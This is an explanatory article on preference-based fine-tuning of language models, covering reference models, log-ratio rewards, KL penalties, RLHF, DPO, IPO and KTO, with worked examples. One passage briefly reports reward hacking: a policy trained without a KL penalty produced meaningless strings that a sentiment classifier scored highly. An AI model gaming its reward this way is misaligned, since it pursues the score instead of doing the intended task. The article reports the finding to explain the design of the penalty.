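# Reference models and log-ratio rewards in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

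## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what is a reference model?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. The aim is to make the model write more like the better responses and less like the worse ones. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all went through a version of this stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024).

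Most versions of preference-based fine-tuning start with two copies of the same model. Training updates one copy, called the policy, and leaves the other, called the reference model, unchanged. A response's score depends on how much the policy's probability for it differs from the reference model's.

### The probability of a response

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on learning from human comparisons, describes training a GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

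The same numbers give the probability of a response that already exists. The program runs the model over the text, looks up the probability of each token that in fact comes next, and multiplies. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The usual notation, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, is π(y|x): the probability that the policy π gives to response y after prompt x. (The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.)

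Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the product of their token probabilities is very small. For 200 tokens at 0.5 each, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is less than the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The sum is called the response's log-probability. For the three-token response it is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 ≈ −4.61, and for the 200-token response it is about −139. A log-probability is never above zero, and responses with values closer to zero are more likely.

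The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A difference of one nat means one probability is about 2.72 times the other, and a difference of ten nats means it is about 22,000 times the other. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so comparing two models on one response takes a single subtraction.

### From pretraining to preference training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Wang and colleagues point out that every token counts equally in this stage, whatever the quality of the text around it. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

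Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but trains the model to predict the tokens of good responses to prompts. The SFT data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, consisted of about 13,000 prompts with demonstration responses written by hired labellers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

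Training a model to imitate human text has two limits. People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert one, and a model that copies human text also copies its faults in proportion to how often they occur. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training, the next stage, teaches the model to select among the answers it can already produce. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code.

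Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, while supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about nine. An influential view holds that these later stages add little knowledge and mostly teach format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that the models' internal representation of a text was largely consistent with that view. In their answers, however, post-training could make a judgment considerably better or worse.

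### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For example, the prompt might ask how long to boil an egg. The chosen response gives times for a soft and a firm yolk, and the rejected one says to boil it until it is done. The label shows which response was chosen, but not how much better it is or why.

Ziegler and colleagues first tried asking for scores from 1 to 10. In principle a score holds more information than a comparison, but labellers could not make fine distinctions consistently. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, many scores bunched around 7 and 8, and the scores drifted as the model's output changed during training. Comparisons avoided most of these problems and were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

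Ouyang and colleagues reduced the labelling work by having labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Today models do much of the judging. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data of Olmo 3 comprised about 260,000 pairs. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of them. Another 125,000 came from a simpler rule, which Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Under this rule, the chosen response comes from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B).

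To learn from such pairs, a training method needs a rule that connects choices to scores. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

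The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen response has reward 2 and the rejected one has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the chosen response 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the rewards are equal and 95% when the difference is 3.

Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the predictions, so pairwise comparisons cannot determine where zero is on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

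Their trained labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which gives a rough idea of realistic reward differences. If every pair had the same reward difference and the labellers judged independently, a difference of about 1.6 would produce that figure. Each labeller would pick the better response 84% of the time, and two labellers would agree when both picked it or both missed it. Real pairs vary, and a single score is a crude summary of human judgment. *Lecture 8* in the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists the ways in which preferences violate the assumption that one score can represent them: they drift, depend on framing, can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have several dimensions that the reward reduces to one number.

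### The frozen reference and KL divergence

"Frozen" means that training does not change the reference model's weights. The training program uses the model only to compute the log-probabilities of responses, so the model need not generate any text during training.

The developer usually copies the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, using one copy as the policy and the other as the reference. Before the first update, both give every possible response the same probability, so the log-ratio, which is the difference between their log-probabilities, is zero for all text. Any later difference results from training. Lambert mentions runs that instead use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute reference to imitate the chosen responses.

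The log-ratio concerns one response. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) extends the comparison to a whole distribution: it is the average log-ratio over the responses that the policy itself would give. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each 0.5, and after training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

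Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero, and any difference makes it positive. It is not strictly a distance, because it depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.511. Because the divergence is weighted by the policy's own probabilities, some changes also increase it much more than others. A policy that goes from 50/50 to 99/1 has a divergence of 0.64 nats from its reference, while one that goes from 99/1 to 50/50 has a divergence of 1.61 nats, because it now puts half its probability on an outcome to which the reference model gave only 1%.

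A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so programs estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios. Ziegler and colleagues, working with continuations of about 24 tokens, steered their policies to a KL divergence of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the policy is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the model from which training started.

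### Two routes from pairs to a trained model

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by training a separate reward model. This is usually another copy of the language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry formula to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. Then the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward used in this step is r(x,y) − β × (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), where r(x,y) is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The subtracted term is a KL penalty, and β controls how strongly it discourages the policy from moving away from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. With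 that value, a summary whose log-probability is 10 nats higher under the policy than under the reference loses one point of reward, where one point is the standard deviation of the original model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The common version of RLHF needs a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward).

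The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy without it, rewarding continuations that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. The policy soon produced meaningless strings that scored well, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent by keeping the policy close to the original model.

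Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on stored pairs of responses, without a separate reward model and without having the policy generate text during training. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio multiplied by β, so the policy and its reference together act as the reward model. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model, and training adjusts the policy so that the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's. The reference model's two log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them, which by Lambert's estimate halves peak memory. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 all used DPO or a variant of it. Many related methods have followed, including a few that don't use a reference model.

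Both routes use a second model only to supply log-probabilities to subtract from the policy's, which takes extra computation. An assistant samples its responses from the policy's distribution, so a developer wants good responses to have high probability. The policy already provides this probability for any response, so why not use it alone as the score?

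## Why is the raw probability of a response a poor measure of its quality?

The probability of a response carries some information about its quality. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences that ranged from very improbable to very probable under a language model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. The worst text below the peak was nonsense, and much of the text above it was repetition. For a news item about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation that soon went back to copying the prompt had a log-probability of −14, while a reasonable continuation of similar length had −74. Ordinary sampling rarely produces text beyond the peak, since less than 0.5% of the probability lies there, but a training method that used probability as its score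 would reward that text most.

Probability is also least informative when comparing responses to the same prompt, which is what a preference pair always does. According to *When are likely answers right?* (2026), a model's more probable answers across a whole dataset are often the correct ones, but among responses to the same prompt, higher probability does not consistently go with correctness. It can still help identify correct responses when the model is already fairly accurate at the task.

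A response can be probable because it is short, uses common words, is a stock phrase, or says something that there are few other ways to say. Text frequency is a convenient name for how probable these features together make a response, regardless of its quality.

### Length

Each token multiplies the probability of a response by a number no greater than one, so adding tokens can never make a response more probable. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token reply has a log-probability of about −14, and a 200-token reply has one of about −139. *Unification-Based Glossing*, a 1995 paper on machine translation, describes the same problem in a program that chose between translations of different lengths. The program compensated by adding 0.5 per word to the log-probability.

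A model's most probable response can even be an empty one. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find several models' most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. For the base model LLaMA-7B, that response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

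These models usually wrote something. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives a short argument for how the empty text can be the most probable one even when typical outputs are long. Suppose a model writes strings of the letters a and b. There is one string of length zero, and there are 1,024 strings of length ten. If the model writes nothing 1% of the time and ten letters 50% of the time, with all ten-letter strings equally likely, each ten-letter string has a probability of about 0.05%. The empty string is then about 20 times as probable as any one of them.

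Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is a common correction for the bias toward short responses, but it can favor long ones instead. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that longer responses had higher averages because later tokens are easier to predict.

### Common words and stock phrases

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures the effect of word choice with length held constant, using pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence whose words range from common to rare. In every base model tested, the log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell steadily as the words became rarer, by 2.58 points on average from the most common group to the rarest. That is a difference of about 26 points between two equally grammatical ten-word sentences. An answer that names a particular drug will therefore tend to be less probable than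 one that just says "medication", even if the user needed the name.

Whole phrases can be common too. Models give unusually high probability to openings such as "To solve this problem", which *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) attributes to their frequency in training text. "I don't know" is probable after almost any question. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is a reasonable reply, but a chatbot that gave it on every turn would be a poor conversation partner.

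### Many wordings of one idea

A good response can also have a low probability because the probability of its meaning is split among different wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives this problem its name and illustrates it with a multiple-choice question that asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. However, a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, not only the four options. Much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", so "whirlpool bath" may end up with less than "puddle".

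Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give it a formula:

competition = the sum, over the listed options, of P(all wordings of the option) − P(the option as written).

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, but the unlisted wordings cannot have a total probability greater than what remains after the listed options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if synonyms of "puddle" accounted for all of the remaining 0.10, the total for puddles would be 0.45, and the model's choice would still be "whirlpool bath".

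With open-ended prompts the split can be far more extreme. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper that has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a model that has learned their distribution perfectly. Each abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one training example in a trillion is faulty, and there are only ten different faulty texts, each of those has a probability of 10⁻¹³, far higher than any good abstract. Sampling from this model would almost never produce a faulty text, but ranking texts by probability would put all ten at the top. The LLaMA results fit this account, because when the base model's most probable output was not empty, the prompt had usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

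### Subtracting what is probable anyway

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable a text y becomes after a text x:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y).

Mutual information compares a text's probability in a given context with its probability in general, so a text that is equally probable in every context gets no credit for it. King and Flanigan (2023), in *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, mention a weighted version from 1994 for extracting technical terms. In the mid-2010s, researchers applied the measure to dialogue models, which tended to produce "I don't know" whatever the user had said. Scoring replies by their mutual information with the user's message made the output more varied, and human judges preferred it. The developers of GPT-3 used a similar ratio on three question-answering datasets in 2020.

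Holtzman and colleagues changed the subtracted term. Language models give erratic estimates of P(y) for a phrase without any context, so they put a short text in front of it that indicates the kind of task. They call the result domain-conditional PMI:

PMI_DC = log P(y|x) − log P(y|x_domain).

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the domain text is "because". The score of "it was 3 AM" is its log-probability after the full prompt minus its log-probability after "because" alone.

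They tested the score on 16 test sets from 13 multiple-choice datasets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters without any further training. Depending on the model, PMI_DC was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets. No rival method exceeded 25%. The gains varied a great deal, and on some datasets the correction did harm. With the largest GPT-3 model, the percentages of correct answers included these:

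| Dataset | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The subtraction may have failed in these two cases because it removed useful clues. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so their high probability helped identify them. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often odd regardless of what came before them, and the subtraction cancels the low probability that results from this oddness.

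It is less certain that competition between wordings explains the gains. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each possible cause or effect and no wordings competed. In one example, "it was 3 AM" originally had a log-probability of −16 and "it was 3:30AM" had −20. After the reversal, the fixed sentence had a log-probability of −12 following either one. Across the dataset, though, reversal raised the accuracy of raw probability for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have masked some of the benefit.

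Wiegreffe and colleagues nearly eliminated the competition by listing the options in the prompt. Models then put almost all their probability on those options, but accuracy did not always improve and fell for two of the six models. PMI_DC always helped when the prompt did not show the options, but it usually hurt the strongest instruction-tuned models. PMI_DC also scores an answer too low if it is correct for many different questions.

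The correction is still in use where the answers contain unusual words. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, compared four scoring rules on 15 base models. A PMI score was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA and for none on HellaSwag. How much to subtract is an open question. King and Flanigan got better results by subtracting only part of the prior log-probability. For medical diagnoses, *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) subtracts all of it and warns that subtracting more can penalise correct diagnoses that are common.

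### A stock reply and a specific one

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the log-probabilities of a response after two different prompts, while the log-ratio compares its log-probabilities under two models given the same prompt. The reference model's log-probability is the baseline for how probable the response is anyway.

In an invented example, a user asks why a home-baked loaf came out dense. Reply A is "There could be many reasons for that." Reply B says the dough probably needed longer to rise and explains how to tell when it is ready. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −12 to A and −45 to B. After some training, the policy assigns −13 to A and −43 to B.

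| | Reply A (stock) | Reply B (specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12 | −45 |
| Policy after some training | −13 | −43 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | +2 |

A's log-probability is still 30 nats higher than B's, so A is about ten trillion times more probable. Both replies started with a log-ratio of zero, however, so the small shift from training is enough to put B ahead by 3 nats when they are ranked by log-ratio.

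If the score were the raw log-probability, B would need to gain another 30 nats on A to match A's score. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) explain in *SimPO* that when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, training on such a score has to inflate the probability of long text to rank the chosen response higher. A model they trained this way wrote long, repetitive responses.

The policy may still not write B, even though B has the higher log-ratio. Measurements on trained models show that many rejected responses remain more probable than the chosen ones. However, the 30 nats refer to one exact wording of B, and the many ways to give the same advice are together much more probable than any one of them.

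### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes anything that shifts a response's log-probability by the same amount in both models. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the changes in its tokens' log-probabilities, so tokens whose probabilities have not changed add nothing to it, no matter how rare or numerous they are.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability cancels the effect of text frequency, but it also removes information about whether a reply is grammatical, on topic and true, much as PMI_DC did on HellaSwag. Before the first update, a good answer and a string of gibberish both have a log-ratio of zero. How much information is lost depends on the texts. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that within the output of a preference-trained model, higher average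 reward came with lower average log-probability under the model before that training.

Frequency effects can return in two ways. If labellers like typical text, training on their labels will make the policy favour it. Training can also amplify an existing difference. Suppose that training makes the policy more confident in general, so that the gap between any two log-probabilities grows by a tenth. The reference model's gap between A and B is 33 nats, so A gains 3.3 nats on B. That would more than cancel B's lead of 3 nats, only because A was more probable to begin with.

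Length can still affect the log-ratio in the same way, because small changes add up over more tokens in a longer response. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 nats, a 20-token response has a log-ratio of 0.4 and a 400-token response has one of 8. Meng and colleagues measured the correlation between response length and average log-probability per token in their trained models. It was 0.82 after training on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 after DPO, and 0.34 after their own method, which divides by length. Despite its higher correlation, the DPO model did not write longer responses than the length-normalised one.

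## Where does the log-ratio reward come from, and how do training losses use it?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the log-ratio from the RLHF objective. It corrects for text frequency because of the form of that objective's KL penalty, though they did not introduce it for that purpose.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

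Without the second term, the best policy would give the highest-reward response every time. The second term penalizes this, especially if the reference model rarely gives that response.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | Reference probability × exp(r/β) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
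| Vague | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| Usable | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | +0.23 |
| Good | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | +1.23 |

A policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 0.5 and pays no penalty. A policy that always gives the good response earns 2 but pays log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The highest possible total is 0.77, and only the probabilities in the fifth column reach it. They come from the fourth column, divided by its sum of 2.154. In general, the optimal policy π* is

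π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. The proof takes four steps:

1. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The policy must now minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over its own responses.
2. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into log[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))].
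3. The denominator adds up to Z(x) over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by Z(x) gives π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average of log(π/π*), minus log Z(x).
4. The average of log(π/π*) is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The policy has no influence on log Z(x). The minimum is therefore at π = π*.

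β sets how much the rewards count relative to the reference probabilities. In the example, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of 13% if β is 5, and 98% if β is 0.2.

This result is older than DPO, but developers cannot use it directly because Z(x) has too many terms to sum. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ different 24-token texts. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error.

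### The reference model as a prior

The formula for π* has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. If β is 1, exp(r/β) is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The conditioning multiplies the probability of a sentence that is 90% likely to be inoffensive by a factor nine times as large as for one that is 10% likely to be.

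On this reading, the KL penalty has a more basic role than guarding against a faulty reward model. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a policy trained only to maximise it would end up repeating the best response and lose the original model's variety. Korbak and colleagues point to losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They note that a related method performs about as well as RLHF, although it minimises a different divergence and is not reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF works because it brings the policy close to a target distribution, and that reward maximisation is incidental.

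The Bayesian account describes the optimum, which a real network may be unable to represent. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the account helps little in choosing settings such as β and does not explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty raised reward model scores but not the true reward.

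### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

DPO uses the formula for π* in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β × log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x).

The reward of a response is thus β times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus β × log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. In the three-response example, this second term is 0.77, and adding it to the log-ratios of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 gives back the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

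The extra term still contains the partition function. However, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice from the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. Their rewards contain the same β × log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it. With ρ for the log-ratio, what remains is the margin:

r_chosen − r_rejected = β × (ρ_chosen − ρ_rejected).

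Everything on the right-hand side is easy to compute. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in the place of π*, so that σ(margin) is the probability that it assigns to the labeller's choice. The DPO loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (ρ_chosen − ρ_rejected)).

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, if all of them answer the same prompt.

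The program from Lambert's textbook groups the four log-probabilities differently. It subtracts the policy's log-probability for the rejected response from its log-probability for the chosen one, does the same for the reference model, and takes the difference between the two results. In this form, the reference model contributes one fixed number to each pair, which measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one under that model.

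### Does this form exclude any rewards?

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β × ρ, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. They subtract β × log Z(x) from the reward of every response to prompt x. Shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, and the shifted reward is exactly β × ρ for that policy.

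The log-ratio form selects one reward from those that differ only by such a constant. The example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, as would rewards of 100, 101 and 102. Because the constant can differ between prompts, a response with an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with an implicit reward of 1 on another.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the loss optimises the objective on a task with a known true reward. A GPT-2 model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the preference labels. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly.

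DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under certain conditions. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the derivation assumes the policy can take any form. They prove that the equivalence no longer strictly holds once training includes constraints such as early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and some such constraint is always present. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum. Until then, the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, not on the rest of the distribution.

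### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × σ(−margin) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The part in square brackets gives the direction of the update, which is to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, and one with a margin of +3 has a weight of 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model's output could degenerate.

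The reference model appears only in the weight. Its log-probabilities are constants, so their gradient is zero and they drop out of the square brackets. The reference model therefore changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

Before the first update, every log-ratio is zero, so every margin is zero too. Each pair therefore has a loss of −log(0.5) ≈ 0.693 and a weight of one half, however rare or common its text is.

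Without the reference model, the loss would use raw log-probabilities in place of log-ratios. For the two replies about the dense loaf of bread, the stock reply A had a log-probability of −12 and the specific reply B had one of −45. With β = 0.1, the margin would start at −3.3 if the labeller preferred B and at +3.3 if the labeller preferred A.

| Labeller's choice | Starting loss and weight with the reference | Starting loss and weight without it |
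|---|---|---|
| B, the specific reply | 0.693 and 0.50 | 3.336 and 0.964 |
| A, the stock reply | 0.693 and 0.50 | 0.036 and 0.036 |

Without the reference, a pair that the model already ranks correctly would have very little weight at the start of training. Here the choice of B would count 27 times as much as the choice of A, only because the model assigns more probability to stock phrases than to specific advice.

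Suppose the labeller chose B, and after some training B's log-ratio is +2 and A's is −1. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.3) = 0.574. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.426, although A is still far more probable than B.

A small β keeps the weight high for longer. The log-ratios must differ by 30 nats to reach a margin of 3 if β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, but by only 6 nats if β is 0.5, which they used for summaries.

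First updates can differ in size even with equal weights. A token to which the model assigns a low probability generally has a larger gradient than one with a high probability, so rare text can still produce bigger changes. Equal weights may also be undesirable. Lambert notes that DPO weights every pair equally, even though preference data could include richer labels than a simple choice, such as how much better one response is.

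Some evidence suggests that the equal start is useful. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of losses that score responses by log-ratios against a baseline. Each loss in the family has a fixed value whenever the policy and the reference are identical, whichever model they are. DPO belongs to the family, but SLiC, an earlier method that compares raw log-probabilities, does not. On seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged the methods in the family to be as good as or better than SLiC and one other method outside it, though the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the equal start.

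### Other losses that use the log-ratio

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, DPO and two later methods, IPO and KTO, all work with the same quantity ρ:

| Method | Training data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Responses from the policy, scored by a reward model | Maximise r − βρ |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Minimise −log σ(β(ρ_chosen − ρ_rejected)) |
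| IPO | Preference pairs | Minimise (ρ_chosen − ρ_rejected − 1/(2β))² |
| KTO | Single responses labelled desirable or undesirable | Minimise 1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀)) for desirable responses and 1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ)) for undesirable ones |

**Reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning uses the log-ratio as a penalty on the reward, while DPO uses it as the score. The two uses are consistent because, at the optimum, the penalised reward, r − βρ, equals β × log Z(x) for every response. In the three-response example, 0 + 0.77, 1 − 0.23 and 2 − 1.23 all equal 0.77. As long as one response has a higher penalised reward than the others, making it more probable improves the objective, but also raises its log-ratio and therefore its penalty. When no further improvement is possible, the penalties exactly offset the differences in reward, so those differences can be calculated from the log-ratios.

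The term β × log Z(x) does not affect the optimum, but ignoring it during reinforcement learning can make the updates very noisy. PPO therefore trains a value model to estimate a baseline, which DPO does not need.

**IPO** (Identity Preference Optimization) addresses a weakness of DPO that appears when labellers always prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal DPO policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. A 100% preference can easily arise by accident. If 80% of people would prefer one response but only one person labels the pair, the observed preference is 100% for whichever response that person picks. RLHF is less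 affected in practice because its reward model usually underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite.

IPO keeps the KL-penalised objective but replaces the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the new reward as the probability that people prefer a response to a random one from the reference model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which uses IPO, explains that this helps because DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term, while a probability cannot exceed one.

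The new reward sets a fixed target for the difference between the log-ratios. For example, if a reference model gives two responses 50% each and people always prefer the first, then the first wins three quarters of the time against a random response, because it always beats the second and a comparison with itself counts as one half. The second wins one quarter of the time. The rewards differ by 0.5, so at the optimum the log-ratios differ by 0.5/β, which is the 1/(2β) in the loss. The first response then has a probability of 62% if β is 1 and 99.3% if β is 0.1. The optimal DPO policy would give it 100% in both cases.

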